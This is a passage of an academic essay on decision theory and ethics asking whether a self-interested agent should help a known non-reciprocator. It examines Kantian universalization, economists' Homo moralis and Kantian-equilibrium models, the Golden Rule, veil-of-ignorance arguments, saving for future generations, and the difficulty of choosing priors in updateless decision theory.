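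These special principles don't apply if Ben openly stays at home, because he then neither deceives nor coerces anyone. Korsgaard's permission to lie depends on a wrongdoer's methods rather than his aims. It even covers lying to a philanthropist who poses as a survey-taker to find people who deserve his money, although Korsgaard thinks it better to tell him that one knows what he is doing. Ann doesn't need special principles to justify staying at home herself. If she refuses openly, Ben knows what she is doing, so she isn't treating him merely as a means.

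If Ben got Ann's help last year with a promise he never meant to keep, and now tries the same trick again, he is using her good will as a tool. Korsgaard quotes Kant's warning against servility: "Do not suffer your rights to be trampled underfoot by others with impunity." Self-respect could then count against helping him. On this account, Ann is permitted to help a known defector, and her general duty to help people gives her some reason to, but she doesn't wrong him by refusing.

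### An exception for known defectors

Step 6 of the argument relies on the assumption that if Ann may not take while acting on one maxim, she may not take at all. But she could act on a different maxim, which is to give except to people she knows will take. If everyone followed it and nobody expected anyone else to take, everyone would give and get 5, just as they would if they gave unconditionally. Universalizing either maxim therefore gives the same result, although the two require Ann to act differently towards Ben, who she knows will take.

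The exception also isn't special pleading, because it applies to conduct that anybody can avoid, unlike Dennis's exception for people called Dennis. It passes Korsgaard's practical test too, since refusing to help defectors protects people from exploitation just as well when everyone does it.

One reply is that Ann can't choose whichever description of her maxim passes Kant's test, because her maxim is the principle she really acts on. If she would have taken from Ben even if he had given, she can't defend herself by saying that her maxim makes an exception for people who don't give. This is a good answer to a hypocrite, but it doesn't work against Ann if she would have given to someone who gave.

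Another reply is to keep other people's conduct out of the maxim. The economists Alger and Weibull (2012) do something like this in *Homo Moralis*. In their version of Kant's formula, they consider only maxims that tell every player to do the same thing, whatever their role. In the donation game, Ann then has to choose between giving and taking. But maxims ordinarily mention circumstances, and Korsgaard's maxim of lying to deceivers mentions what the other person has done.

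In *Experiment-inspired comments on John Roemer's theory of cooperation*, Bosch-Domènech and Silvestre (2017) point out that Kant wrote of universal maxims, not universal actions. In one version of their example, two players get €100 each if they choose different acts, but no more than €10 each if they choose the same one. Players who look for the best act for everyone to perform get €10. Bosch-Domènech and Silvestre suggest that the Kantian maxim here could be to do the opposite of what one's opponent does. If that counts as a maxim, "give to those who give" seems to count as one too.

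Allowing any description creates the opposite problem. Natalie Gold's review of *How We Cooperate*, a 2019 book by the economist John Roemer, describes workers who share what they produce. A worker can ask whether she would like everyone to work 10 per cent more or to take a two-hour nap. Both questions are about everyone doing the same thing, but which one leads to an efficient amount of work depends on how the workers divide the product. Gold warns that a theorist who is free to choose the rule after the fact can explain any behaviour. Grillo (2026) proposes a stricter standard for players in unequal positions, under which their strategies are alike if together they divide the gains from cooperation equally or proportionally. This helps determine how much each player should contribute, but not whether Ann should contribute when Ben won't.

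The formula does better if one asks which exceptions Ann could will, because the answer differs among the four kinds of non-reciprocator. She can't easily will an exception for people who are unable to repay, since she may break her own leg one day and need help. An exception for people who have already given fails for much the same reason false promises do. If people stopped helping once they had received their share, nobody would help first in the hope of a return. But she can will an exception for people who refuse to help, because she can make sure she is never one of them.

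The predicting defector is a harder case. If Ben stays at home only because he expects Ann to do so, he may be following the same maxim as she is. Two people who give to everyone except known takers could each expect the other to take, and so both would take. Even if everyone adopted this maxim, then, they wouldn't be guaranteed 5 each, as they would be if everyone always gave. Ann could solve this by limiting the exception to people who would take even from someone they expected to give. The formula of universal law doesn't rule out that narrower exception, so it doesn't by itself require her to help an unconditional defector.

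### Morality as a weight on payoffs

Alger and Weibull avoid the problem of describing maxims by building universalization into what an agent wants. Let π(*x*, *y*) be the payoff to a player who does *x* while the other does *y*. An agent whom they call *Homo moralis* maximizes

(1 − *k*) × π(*x*, *y*) + *k* × π(*x*, *x*),

where *k*, the degree of morality, lies between 0 and 1. The first term is what the agent actually gets, and the second is what it would get if the other player acted as it does. An agent with *k* = 0 cares only about its own payoff, while one with *k* = 1 does whatever would be best for it if everyone did the same.

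In the donation game, Ann's acts have these values for her:

| | Ben gives | Ben takes |
|---|---|---|
| **Ann gives** | 5 | 5*k* |
| **Ann takes** | 7 − 5*k* | 2 |

If Ben takes, giving is better when 5*k* is more than 2, so she helps a known defector when *k* is above 0.4. If Ben gives, the threshold is the same. What she knows about him makes no difference. As with correlation under EDT, the threshold in general is *c*/*b*, the cost divided by the benefit. (In other prisoner's dilemmas the change can be gradual. Alger and Weibull plot one in which a lone defector gets 7, two cooperators 5 each, two defectors 3 each and a lone cooperator 2. When both players have the same *k* and may randomize, they never cooperate if *k* is below a quarter, always do if it is above two-thirds, and cooperate with some probability in between.)

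Christiano's *K*, the value Ann places on a unit of Ben's harvest, has the same threshold of 0.4, but *k* measures something else. Suppose a fallen tree blocks the road, and it takes two people to move it. Ann and Ben get 5 each if both turn up and 2 each if both stay at home. If only one turns up, that person gets 0 and the other gets 2. Ann knows that Ben is staying at home. However much she cares about him, she should stay at home too, because turning up wouldn't help him. But if her *k* is above 0.4, she turns up anyway, even though she can't move the tree alone. In the donation game, a moral agent's sacrifice does benefit Ben, but that benefit isn't part of her reason for making it.

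Alger and Weibull also ask which *k* evolution would favour. In their model, people meet in pairs without knowing each other's preferences, and those who get higher material payoffs become more common. The result depends on the *index of assortativity*, which is the chance that someone of a very rare type meets another of the same type. Call it *s*. Suppose that nearly everyone does *y*, and a few newcomers do *x*. A newcomer meets another newcomer with probability *s* and otherwise meets an established resident, so its average payoff is

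(1 − *s*) × π(*x*, *y*) + *s* × π(*x*, *x*).

*Homo moralis* maximizes this formula when *k* = *s*. If the residents have that degree of morality, *y* already maximizes it, so no newcomer can do better. Evolution therefore favours *k* = *s*.

If people meet at random, *s* is zero and evolution favours selfishness. If two full siblings each copy the preferences of one parent chosen at random, they copy the same parent half the time, so *s* is 0.5 and evolution favours giving in the donation game. For half-siblings, *s* is 0.25 and evolution favours taking.

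*Homo Moralis and Regular Altruists* gives a counterexample to the central result and shows how to repair it. It also shows that the result fails if players can settle on randomized or asymmetric equilibria. With randomized equilibria, any stable preference leads to the same behaviour as ordinary altruism. Even where the original result holds, it doesn't show that evolution would favour helping a known defector. Moral agents succeed in the model because the stranger they meet may be like them, and they can't find out before they choose.

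### Roemer and the need for trust

In *Kantian optimization*, Roemer (2012) changes how players choose but leaves their preferences as they are. Players usually ask what is best for them given what the others do. When each player's act is the best reply to the other's, the pair is a *Nash equilibrium*, and in the donation game the only such pair is for both to take. Roemer's Kantian players instead ask which strategy they would like everyone to play. If they all prefer the same one, it is a *simple Kantian equilibrium*. Considering only her own harvest, Ann would rather both give than both take, so she gives.

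This question leaves out what Ben will actually do, but Roemer doesn't conclude that Ann must help him even when she knows he will take. He thinks people cooperate in this way when they trust each other, and that trust has to come from past experience. In a passage that Bosch-Domènech and Silvestre quote, he writes that "Nash equilibrium is the rational solution of the truly one-shot game." As Gold describes his view, people want to do the right thing provided they expect others to do it too. Ann doesn't expect this of a known defector, so Roemer's theory gives her no reason to help one.

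Bosch-Domènech and Silvestre's experiments give some evidence that trust plays a role. In a one-shot prisoner's dilemma for money, 13 of 46 participants (28 per cent) cooperated. When the experimenters assured participants that the other player was cooperating, 49 per cent did, whereas in Shafir and Tversky's experiment such knowledge made people less likely to cooperate. Another 20 people faced the same payoffs, but with the temperature in Istanbul in place of the other player's choice. None of them chose the dominated option, so the cooperators probably weren't just confused about the payoffs. The reason cooperators gave most often was that cooperating made joint earnings higher, and the next most common was that it was the choice they would like everyone to make.

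### A moral payoff that Ben can't affect

Studtmann and Gouri Suresh (2020), in *Universalizing and the we*, let the players decide whether to reason in a Kantian way. As well as giving or taking, each player can "universalize", and then receives a psychic payoff equal to what they would have received if both players had acted as they did. The crops are still whatever the original game makes them. In the donation game, Ann's psychic payoffs are:

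| Ann's choice | Ben gives | Ben takes |
|---|---|---|
| Give and universalize | 5 | 5 |
| Take and universalize | 2 | 2 |
| Give without universalizing | 5 | 0 |
| Take without universalizing | 7 | 2 |

If Ann gives and universalizes, her psychic payoff is 5 whatever Ben does, even though she has no corn when he takes. Studtmann and Gouri Suresh compare this difference to the peace of mind that comes with forgiveness, and the low payoff for taking and universalizing to guilt.

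By this table, if Ann knows that Ben will take, she does best to give and universalize, which gets her 5 rather than 2. If she knows that he will give, she does best to take without universalizing, which gets her 7. She would then help a defector and exploit a cooperator, which would be very odd as a morality. Studtmann and Gouri Suresh exclude this pattern by requiring that both players be able to follow a moral rule. They look for a probability of giving that is in equilibrium when both players use it. If Ben gives with probability *p*, taking without universalizing is worth 2 + 5*p* to Ann, which equals the 5 she gets from giving and universalizing when *p* is 0.6. The moral rule is therefore to give three times in five. If a lone taker got 20 instead of 7, the rule would be to give only one time in six.

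Two people who follow this rule harvest 3.8 each on average, compared with 2 each if both took. Against someone who always takes, Ann harvests 0.8 on average and the taker harvests 5. *Universalizing and the we* still puts her average psychic payoff at 5, but only because it has her evaluate the rule as if the other player also followed it. Given Ben's actual behaviour, her average psychic payoff is 3.8, because two times in five she takes without universalizing and gets only 2. Studtmann and Gouri Suresh also acknowledge that ordinary people may not be able to get such payoffs just by deciding to.

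### "I am just me"

The game theorist Ken Binmore thinks all such reasoning rests on a mistake. In *Why all the fuss?* (Binmore 2015), he recalls that his mother used to ask what would happen if everybody behaved as badly as he did. He would silently answer, "I am not everybody; I am just me." If his behaviour had no effect on anyone else's, he saw no reason to care what would happen if it did. The objection is especially strong when Ben has already taken, because Ann can then get only 2 or 0, not the 5 she would get if both gave.

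Binmore accepts that everyone doing something is sometimes a good reason to do it too. Rasmusen (1995), reviewing Binmore's *Playing Fair*, notes that reciprocity in repeated games may justify something very like Kant's imperative. But because this justification relies on reciprocity, it doesn't support cooperating with someone known not to reciprocate.

Defenders of the economic models can answer that these models describe an agent's values, not its beliefs. Alger and Weibull's Ann knows that Ben has taken and that she will get 0 if she gives. She gives because she cares about acting as she would have everyone act, and no fact about Ben makes that a mistake. The same answer works for Studtmann and Gouri Suresh, whose agents value the psychic payoffs they receive. It fits Roemer less well, since he says he changes how agents optimize and not what they prefer. One of his arguments, which Bosch-Domènech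 and Silvestre quote, is that in a symmetric game between equally capable players, whatever one decides, the other will decide too. That is a belief about the other player, and Ann knows it is false of Ben.

Binmore (2006), in *Why do people cooperate?*, makes an objection that also applies to the values answer. With enough parameters, a theorist can describe any consistent behaviour as maximizing something, so finding a *k* that fits somebody's cooperation explains little unless it also predicts what that person will do in new situations. He doubts that such predictions succeed. He reports that somewhat more than half of participants in prisoner's dilemma experiments cooperate the first time they play, but that in games about contributing to a common fund, which pose the same problem for larger groups, about 90 per cent contribute nothing once they have had practice.

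The values answer also gives up much of what Kant wanted. If Ann helps Ben because her *k* is 0.6, an Ann whose *k* is 0.1 has no reason to help him, and the model can't show that she ought to have a higher *k*. Ann's reason to help is hypothetical, because it depends on what she values. Binmore accepts this because he holds that only hypothetical imperatives make sense. Lahno, in *Making Sense of Categorical Imperatives*, replies that real moral practice includes norms in categorical form, and must do so if Binmore's theory of how morality evolved is correct. Lahno may well be right that people live by such norms, but an Ann who doesn't already accept a norm of helping known defectors would still need a reason to accept it.

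## The Golden Rule, reversed roles and the veil of ignorance

Many people already accept a norm that seems to require helping known defectors. Under the Golden Rule, people should do to others as they would have others do to them, with no exception for those who give nothing back. It is easy to confuse with two other rules that lead to quite different treatment of non-reciprocators:

- **The Golden Rule:** treat others as you would want them to treat you.
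- **The reciprocity rule:** treat others as they treat you.
- **The reversed-roles rule:** treat others as they would have treated you in your place.

The names "golden rule" and "silver rule" don't have standard meanings. In the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Golden Rule*, the "silver rule" is a negative version that forbids doing to others what one would not want from them. *The Golden Rule of Benevolence versus the Silver Rule of Reciprocity* uses the same name for reciprocity. Bergstrom (2009), in *Ethics, Evolution, and Games Among Family and Neighbors*, traces the oldest known golden rule to *The Eloquent Peasant*, an Egyptian tale nearly four thousand years old. It recommends helping a person who may help you, in order to get him to do so. This version gives Ann no reason to help Ben if she knows he will do nothing in return.

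### Three rules and four Bens

| Ben | Golden Rule | Reciprocity rule | Reversed-roles rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unconditional defector | Help | Don't help | Don't help |
| Predicting defector | Help | Don't help | Either answer fits |
| Unable to repay | Help | No reason to help | Help |
| Has already given | Help | Help | Probably help |

The reciprocity rule depends only on what Ben has done. If he broke his leg before he could do anything for Ann, she owes him nothing under this rule, however willing he was. Under the reversed-roles rule, she brings in his corn because he would have brought in hers. If he has already helped her and is about to emigrate, she should probably help him under the reversed-roles rule too. His helping first is good evidence, though not proof, that he would also have repaid a favour.

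The predicting defector is a harder case for the reversed-roles rule. He works for neighbours who would work for him, so he would have helped Ann only if she were willing to help him. Under that rule, she should therefore help him if she is already willing to, and needn't if she isn't. The Golden Rule avoids this circularity because it starts from what she would want, which doesn't depend on what Ben would do.

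The reversed-roles rule looks a lot like updateless decision theory, but the two differ when a neighbour with a broken leg would have helped anybody. A self-interested updateless Ann leaves his corn in the field, because her policy made no difference to what he would have done. Under the reversed-roles rule, she harvests it because he would have helped her. Many people will think this fairer, but a purely self-interested Ann does not have to accept fairness as a reason.

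Scholars disagree about whether the Golden Rule requires helping an unconditional defector. According to *The Possibility of Evolution and Morality*, Derek Parfit took the usual wordings to prescribe "unconditional altruism". Bergstrom's formal version also prescribes it, since each player must choose the act that is best for the other, given what the other is doing. When Ben takes, he gets 7 if Ann gives and 2 if she takes, so she gives. Giving is her dominant choice, just as taking is for a selfish player.

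Bergstrom distinguishes the Golden Rule from loving one's neighbour as oneself, which he interprets as maximizing the sum of both payoffs. In the donation game that also leads Ann to give, because every gift adds 3 to the total. But suppose two givers got 5 each, two takers got 4 each, and if only one player gave, the giver got nothing and the taker got 6. If Ben has taken, Ann would lose 4 by giving and he would gain 2. She would take if she valued his payoff as much as her own, but under Bergstrom's version of the Golden Rule she would still give. He gives the example of two friends who each think an $80 bottle of scotch is worth $60. Each would like to receive one, so under the Golden Rule each buys one for the other, and both end up $20 worse off.

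The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy interprets the Golden Rule less strictly, as mainly encouraging people to consider others as equals. It places the rule in small groups whose members notice when somebody takes more than they give, and treats turning the other cheek as a separate precept. This reading makes the rule easier to live by, but a weak argument for helping Ben, who is dealing with Ann only once and has nothing to fear from the neighbours.

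### Deriving the Golden Rule from self-interest

If Ann doesn't already accept the strict version, she may want to know what she would gain by following it. Gary Drescher tried to answer this in his 2009 talk. He starts with a prisoner's dilemma in which both players want only money and both can work out the right way to get it. He then extends the argument to cases where the person Ann can help is not the person who can help her. With Carl able to help Ann, and Ann able to help Ben, it goes like this:

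1. Ann and Carl both solve such problems correctly, and each knows this about the other.
2. Ann can therefore predict Carl's answer by finding the right answer herself, much as she can predict what he will get when he adds two numbers.
3. If she were to help Ben, that would be what correct reasoners do in such a position, and Carl would help her. If she were to refuse, he would refuse too.
4. Carl's help is worth 5 to her, and helping Ben costs her 2.
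5. She should therefore help Ben, and so treat him as she would want Carl to treat her.

Drescher thinks this holds even if Carl will never find out what Ann did, and even if she already knows that he has helped her. He compares the second case to Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes. Carl has already brought in Ann's corn, but if she were to refuse Ben, Carl would have refused her. In his book *Good and Real* (2006), Drescher calls this relation *subjunctive reciprocity*. Ann helps Ben for the sake of Carl's help, although she doesn't cause it, and her reason is still her own harvest.

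Under CDT or EDT, Ann would reply that Carl's help is no longer in doubt and that she may as well keep her 2. So the derivation gets from ordinary self-interest to the Golden Rule only if she follows a theory such as FDT, under which she doesn't treat his choice as fixed.

Even with that theory, Drescher's argument supports something narrower than the Golden Rule, which makes no exception for people who refuse to help. Suppose Ann knows that Carl refused to help her. If correct reasoners help, his refusal shows that he isn't a correct reasoner, and the argument no longer connects his choice to hers. Or suppose Carl did help, but Ben is an unconditional defector. If Ann refuses to help Ben, this implies at most that Carl would refuse to help defectors, which wouldn't affect Ann because she isn't one.

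It is also unclear how many real people the argument covers. Drescher acknowledges that it assumes perfectly rational participants who know that the others are rational too. He would like to show that a weaker link between ordinary people's choices is enough, but says he knows of no satisfactory treatment of the question.

Without perfect rationality, the argument supports helping only to the extent that the neighbours' choices are linked. Suppose one neighbour in twenty reasons exactly as Ann does, and the rest choose independently of her. If she doesn't know which kind Carl is, her helping Ben makes it 5 percentage points more likely that Carl helps her. That raises her expected payoff by 0.25, but helping Ben lowers it by 2. She would gain by helping Ben only if Carl's help were worth more than 40 to her.

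Oesterheld doubts that many people reason in this way. He quotes explanations from a game of this kind that Hofstadter ran with twenty friends and colleagues, fourteen of whom defected. One cooperator said he didn't want to go on record as a defector in an international journal, and another had flipped a coin. Scott Buresh came closer to Hofstadter's argument. He assumed that everybody was going through the same mental process as he was, and noticed that he wanted to cooperate about a third of the time. He concluded that about a third of the others would cooperate, calculated that he would then make about three times as much by defecting, and defected. He used the similarity to predict what the others would do, but didn't count it as a reason to cooperate.

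According to Oesterheld, Drescher thinks people already take such links into account without having a theory of them, which leaves them vulnerable to plausible arguments for defecting. A 2009 study by Fischer gives this some support, finding that people were more likely to cooperate in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma if they thought the other player was likely to choose as they did. But this could be because people who cooperate out of kindness assume that others are kind too. Oesterheld concludes that people who take this reasoning seriously don't correlate strongly with the average person. If so, Drescher's argument gives Ann a reason to help strangers only where people like her are common or helping requires very little of her.

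### The veil of ignorance

Another way to defend impartial rules is to consider what people would choose if they didn't know who they would be. The economist John Harsanyi and the philosopher John Rawls both based theories of social justice on choices made behind such a *veil of ignorance*. *Behind the Veil of Ignorance* (Kariv and Zame, 2009) quotes Harsanyi's description of people who do not know their social position, their talents or "their own special interests in the society".

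Harsanyi and Rawls disagreed about how to choose behind the veil of ignorance. Harsanyi's chooser has an equal chance of being anyone, and so prefers whatever makes people best off on average. Gustafsson (2018) explains in *The Difference Principle Would Not Be Chosen behind the Veil of Ignorance* that Rawls's parties can't assign any probabilities to who they will turn out to be. Rawls argued that they should follow *maximin*, choosing the option whose worst outcome is best.

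An updateless agent reasons as if it didn't know its situation, as people do behind the veil of ignorance, but it still knows whose interests it wants to serve. An updateless Ann sets aside only what she has learned about the world, so she still wants a good harvest for Ann. Behind the veil, she also doesn't know whether Ann's harvest or Ben's will be hers.

In an example from Bergstrom, a coin toss decides which of two neighbours gets $100 and which gets $20, and each can then give the other any part of their money. Suppose the value of money to each of them is its square root, so that an extra dollar matters more to someone who has less. If the winner always gives the loser $40, both end up with $60, which has a value of 7.75. If nobody shares, each has an even chance of getting a value of 10 or 4.47, which averages 7.24. Someone choosing behind Harsanyi's veil would therefore have the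 winner share. An updateless Ann would also share if she won, provided that Ben would share if and only if she would.

Now suppose Ben never shares, whatever Ann is like, and Ann has just won.

| How Ann might choose | Value of sharing | Value of keeping | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Updateless, caring only about Ann | 6.11 | 7.24 | Keep |
| Behind the veil, equally likely to be Ann or Ben | 7.75 | 7.24 | Share |

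The updateless figures are her averages before the toss. A policy of sharing would leave her with $60 when she wins and still $20 when she loses, so she keeps the money. Behind the veil, Ann might turn out to be Ben, so what he would have done doesn't matter. Maximin also favours sharing, since the poorer of the two then has $60 instead of $20.

The veil can therefore support helping an unconditional defector, although its two versions lead to different choices in the donation game itself. If Ben has taken and Ann gives, she gets 0 and he gets 7. If she also takes, they get 2 each. Harsanyi's chooser prefers an average of 3.5 to one of 2, so Ann gives. Under maximin she takes, because giving would leave one of them with nothing.

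Wei Dai's *Where do selfish values come from?* discusses how the two kinds of ignorance are related. One design for a selfish agent has fixed values that include a detailed description of the agent. Such an agent can be updateless and stay selfish, and it pays Omega after the coin lands tails. In another design, the agent starts out caring about everyone, and with each observation it stops caring about anyone who hasn't made the same observation. This agent refuses to pay Omega. An AI built this way would freeze its present selfish values, because doing so serves those values best. A human might instead decide that it was a mistake to let observations change their values, and return to earlier ones. Someone who returned to the values they had before their first observation would no longer be selfish. Dai doesn't know whether people should freeze their values, rewind them or leave them alone.

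### Saving for people who cannot repay

Later generations are the largest group of people who can never repay a benefit. The reciprocity rule gives no reason to help them, since they have not yet done anything. The Golden Rule does, because most people are glad that earlier generations left them something. Rawls wanted to derive a duty to save for later generations from the veil of ignorance, but he ran into a difficulty.

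Rawls's parties all know that they belong to the same generation, but not which one. Each wants the highest possible standard of living. Earlier generations have either saved for them or not, and nothing the parties agree on can change that, so they do best to save nothing. Rawls did not use maximin to set the rate of saving, because the first generation is the worst off and saving makes it worse off still.

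Rawls later adopted a constraint from the philosopher Jane English. The parties must choose a principle that the members of any generation would adopt for themselves and want all earlier generations to have followed. This is close to the Golden Rule, with earlier generations in the role of Carl and later ones in the role of Ben.

Gustafsson and Mogensen (2025), in *Future generations and the evidential veil of ignorance*, object that the constraint seems ad hoc and that it is unclear what it means to want earlier generations to have followed a principle. If people are glad to be alive, perhaps they should want their ancestors to have saved in exactly the way that led to their own birth, however peculiar that was. But it would be absurd to say that leading to their birth is enough to make that pattern of saving just.

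The constraint also fails for a first generation that can either consume everything and leave no descendants, or save and have descendants who live much better than it does. The parties know that they exist, so if their choice determines whether there will be a second generation, they must be the first. They then prefer to save nothing, and they can want every earlier generation to have done the same, because there were none.

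In Gustafsson and Mogensen's solution, the parties no longer believe that their agreement causes any principle to govern society. They treat it only as evidence of which principle does, and they follow EDT. Rawls's theory already has them assume that everyone complies with the principles they choose, and Gustafsson and Mogensen extend this assumption to past and future generations. If the parties agree on a principle that requires saving, they learn that earlier generations saved for them.

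The parties are then in much the same position as players on the donation ladder who don't know their numbers. If there are ten generations of equal size, and each can either consume 2 units or save them to give the next generation 5, the parties can expect 4.5 by agreeing to save and 2 by agreeing to consume.

The solution also answers the objections to the constraint. The parties already know that they are alive, so no agreement can be good news about that, and they have no special reason to choose the peculiar savings plan that led to their birth. They also can't infer that they are the first generation from the fact that their agreement is evidence about whether a second generation exists but not about whether they themselves exist. Similarly, someone who knows who his father is, but not who a masked man is, can't conclude that the masked man isn't his father. If the parties agree to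 save, they may turn out to belong to the better-off second generation.

How much they should save is harder to settle when nobody is sure that later generations will exist. In one of Gustafsson and Mogensen's cases, the first generation has a standard of living of 5 if it doesn't save and 1 if it does. Saving gives an even chance of a second generation at 13. The value of saving depends on how the parties divide their uncertainty:

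| What the parties treat as equally likely | Value of saving | Value of not saving |
|---|---|---|
| Being in either generation, each judged on the condition that it exists | 7 | 5 |
| Each position that might exist | 5 | 5 |
| The two chance outcomes, and then each generation within an outcome | 4 | 5 |

Gustafsson and Mogensen defend the method in the last row, which amounts to maximizing the expected average standard of living. Their main argument is that the other two can lead to plans that are worse for everyone, however chance turns out. For the method in the first row, they imagine a first generation that can either settle now, with an even chance of a standard of living of 2 or 10, or wait. If it waits, it has an even chance of 11. Otherwise it must choose between having 3 with no successors and having 7 with successors who have only 1. By this method, having successors is then better,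 because the average of 7 and 1 is higher than 3. The first generation can foresee that choice, which makes waiting worth 5 and settling worth 6, so it settles. But waiting and then having no successors would have given it 3 or 11 instead of 2 or 10.

The method in the last row avoids this result because it assigns waiting a value of 7.5. But it sometimes favours an option that gives each generation a lower expected standard of living, given that the generation exists. Gustafsson and Mogensen answer that the parties needn't mind, because the options also differ in how likely the parties are to belong to each generation. They grant that average utilitarianism faces well-known moral objections. These objections don't matter to parties who care only about their own ends, but they may still count against defining justice by what such parties would choose.

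Gustafsson and Mogensen show that if justice is what these parties would agree to, it can require sacrifices for people who will never repay them, even without assuming that the parties care about their descendants. This is a considerable improvement on Rawls's constraint. But Gustafsson and Mogensen stipulate that the parties use EDT and believe everyone complies. Parties who followed CDT and regarded their agreement only as evidence would have no reason to prefer one principle to another.

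Ann has much less reason to save than the parties do, because she knows which generation she belongs to and can see what her grandparents left her. If she follows EDT, her own saving tells her nothing more about theirs, so she has no selfish reason to do what justice requires. If she is updateless, she may have one, but only if her grandparents' saving depended closely enough on what someone who reasons like her would do for her own grandchildren. But real grandparents mostly saved because they loved their families. If Ann belongs to the first generation, nobody saved for her, so she has a selfish reason to save only if she may still count the possibility of having been born later.

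## Which state of ignorance to reason from

Whether Ann may still count the possibility of having been born later depends on which of her beliefs she reasons from. The same is true of every loss an updateless agent accepts for the sake of something that might have happened. Take the game in which a coin decides whether Ann or Ben has the chance to give, and Ben would give exactly when Ann would. A policy of giving has positive expected value only if Ann's prior probability of being the giver is below 5/7. Suppose Ann thought the coin was fair, while her cousin Clara, who plays the same game with Ben, thought it had a four in five chance of picking her. The policy is then worth 1.5 to Ann and −0.6 to Clara. If the coin picks each of them in her own game, then under UDT Ann gives and Clara keeps her 2, even though both know how the coin landed and what Ben would have done.

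If the cousins updated, they would both keep the 2. People who start with different priors usually come to agree as they share evidence, because the evidence gradually outweighs the priors. Ann and Clara can't settle their disagreement that way, since under UDT nothing they learn changes the weights they started with.

The prior matters less in "all-upside" cases, which Abram Demski (2018) distinguishes from "mixed-upside" ones in *Two Types of Updatelessness*. Suppose a predictor fills a box only if it expects the agent to leave a smaller prize behind, but has so little computing power that the agent can work out what it will predict. An agent that commits to leaving the smaller prize, without first working out the prediction, finds the box full. The agent that makes the sacrifice also gets the benefit, so the case is all-upside. Omega's coin is a mixed-upside case because the agent asked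 to make the sacrifice would have benefited only if the coin had landed the other way. Helping a Ben who had no chance to give is also mixed-upside, so Ann has to know which prior to use.

### Beliefs from when?

Ann's prior could be her earliest beliefs, those she had when she first thought about such choices, or those she ought to have started with. The timing can change what she should do. Suppose she knew at first only that the coin favoured one of them by four to one, and that each was equally likely to be the one favoured. Before the toss she learned that it favoured her, and it then picked her.

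Suppose Ben would have asked what she would do if *this* coin picked her. Her best policy is then to give if the coin favours Ben and keep the 2 if it favours her, which is worth 1.8 on average, against 1.5 for always giving. She therefore keeps the 2 whether she reasons from before or after she learned about the coin.

But Ben might have asked what she would do if their positions, including the coin's bias, were reversed. A policy of giving when the coin favours and picks her would then lose her 2 with a prior probability of 0.4, and gain her 5 with the same probability, in the case where the coin favours and picks Ben. If she reasons from her earliest beliefs, she gives, because the policy gains her 1.2 on average. If she reasons from her beliefs just before the toss, she keeps the 2, because she has already ruled out the case in which giving would have benefited her.

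*Doubts about Updatelessness* (2018) proves more generally that learning a fact can't make an agent worse off on average if everyone who forecasts its behaviour holds that fact fixed. The agent should therefore learn as many such facts as it can before choosing a policy. So which prior Ann should use depends partly on what Ben was trying to forecast.

An agent's earliest beliefs are a poor basis for choosing a policy. A newborn has no beliefs about coins, and an artificial agent starts with whatever prior its builders gave it. To learn about an unfamiliar world, it needs a prior that gives some weight to many strange possibilities. Demski's *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* (2024) describes one such possibility, a world where lizards richly reward agents whose policy is to refuse to pay Omega on Earth. If the agent's prior gives this world a one-in-a-million chance, a reward of about $5 billion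 there outweighs the $4,950 that paying Omega is worth on average. A UDT agent would then refuse to pay, even after a lifetime of evidence that it lives on Earth.

One of Demski's readers objected that updating agents can have foolish priors too, such as a strong belief in a god who rewards people after death for never eating apples. Demski answered that evidence can lower an updating agent's confidence in such a god, whereas a UDT agent keeps using the weight it gave the god at the start.

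Using the beliefs Ann had when she first thought about such choices would avoid the lizards, but it makes her decision depend on when she happened to start thinking about them. In Nesov's original problem, Omega gives no warning. An agent that had never considered such an offer would first think about it after learning that the coin had landed tails, so it would refuse. Another agent would pay because it had read about the problem the week before. An agent's first thoughts about such choices can also be bad. In *The Commitment Races problem*, Kokotajlo (2019) recalls resolving to be updateless from the moment of first learning about the idea, and later being glad that no real commitment had been possible.

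Demski prefers something closer to an ideal prior. Suppose engineers know exactly what humans want and can build a UDT agent to pursue it, but still have to choose its prior. They would like to use humanity's own prior, which they have narrowed down to two candidates, one of which would lead to catastrophe. They would surely want the agent to find out which candidate was right instead of acting forever on a mixture of the two. Demski thinks people are in this agent's position, because they are still working out which prior they endorse.

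So a prior can be wrong in some way other than being inaccurate. The most accurate belief about Omega's coin is that it landed tails, so anyone who tells the agent to reason from even odds needs a standard other than accuracy. Demski suggests treating a coin as fair if its toss fits naturally into a series with about as many heads as tails and no pattern the agent could exploit. That might settle the dispute between Ann and Clara, who could look up the coin's record. It is much less clear what series Ann's birth into the first generation would belong to.

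### When the coin is a fact of mathematics

Omega could also use a mathematical fact, such as whether a distant digit of π is odd or even. Someone who hasn't calculated the digit may reasonably think both equally likely, although only one answer was ever possible. This is *logical uncertainty*, which an agent can remove by thinking alone. To pay Omega here, an updateless agent has to disregard a calculation as well as an observation.

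Demski doubts that there is a good way to set how much an agent should disregard. An agent that disregards too little still knows the digit and refuses Omega's offer, while one that disregards too much no longer understands the offer and may do anything.

Demski's example is a large number that may or may not be prime. Suppose the number has 100 digits and ends in 7. Omega says it isn't prime and asks the agent for $100. If the number had been prime, Omega would have paid the agent $10,000, provided that the agent would pay the $100 when the number isn't prime. Paying is the better policy if the probability that the number is prime is above 1/101.

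| What the agent takes into account | Probability of a prime | Average value of paying | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing about primes | 1/2 | $4,950 | Pay |
| How common primes of this size are | 1/230 | −$56 | Refuse |
| Also that the number ends in 7 | 1/92 | $10 | Pay |
| The result of a full test | 0 | −$100 | Refuse |

Each row adds a little mathematical knowledge, and the choice changes every time. UDT has no criterion for which row is the right place to stop.

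An earlier proposal by Demski, *Policy Selection Solves Most Problems* (2017), divides the agent's thinking into two stages. The agent uses a *logical inductor*, a program that assigns probabilities to mathematical statements and improves them the longer it runs. After a short run, the agent chooses a policy that specifies what to do with the results as the program continues. If the short run is too brief to reveal the digit of π, the agent adopts a policy of paying.

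Demski calls this "a dirty trick". It doesn't specify how long the first stage should last. If the stage is too short, the agent chooses its policy while its beliefs are still unreliable, and if it is too long, the agent learns the answer and refuses. The agent is also stuck with its policy, even if more thought would have led it to a better one.

The third weakness appears in a problem called Troll Bridge. A troll blows up a bridge if the agent crosses it only as a random experiment, which learning programs sometimes need to make. Crossing for any other reason is safe. But the agent can use Löb's theorem to conclude that crossing would end badly, so it crosses only as an experiment, and the troll blows up the bridge. Demski was fairly sure of this result but had not checked the proof in detail. A shorter first stage would only delay the problem.

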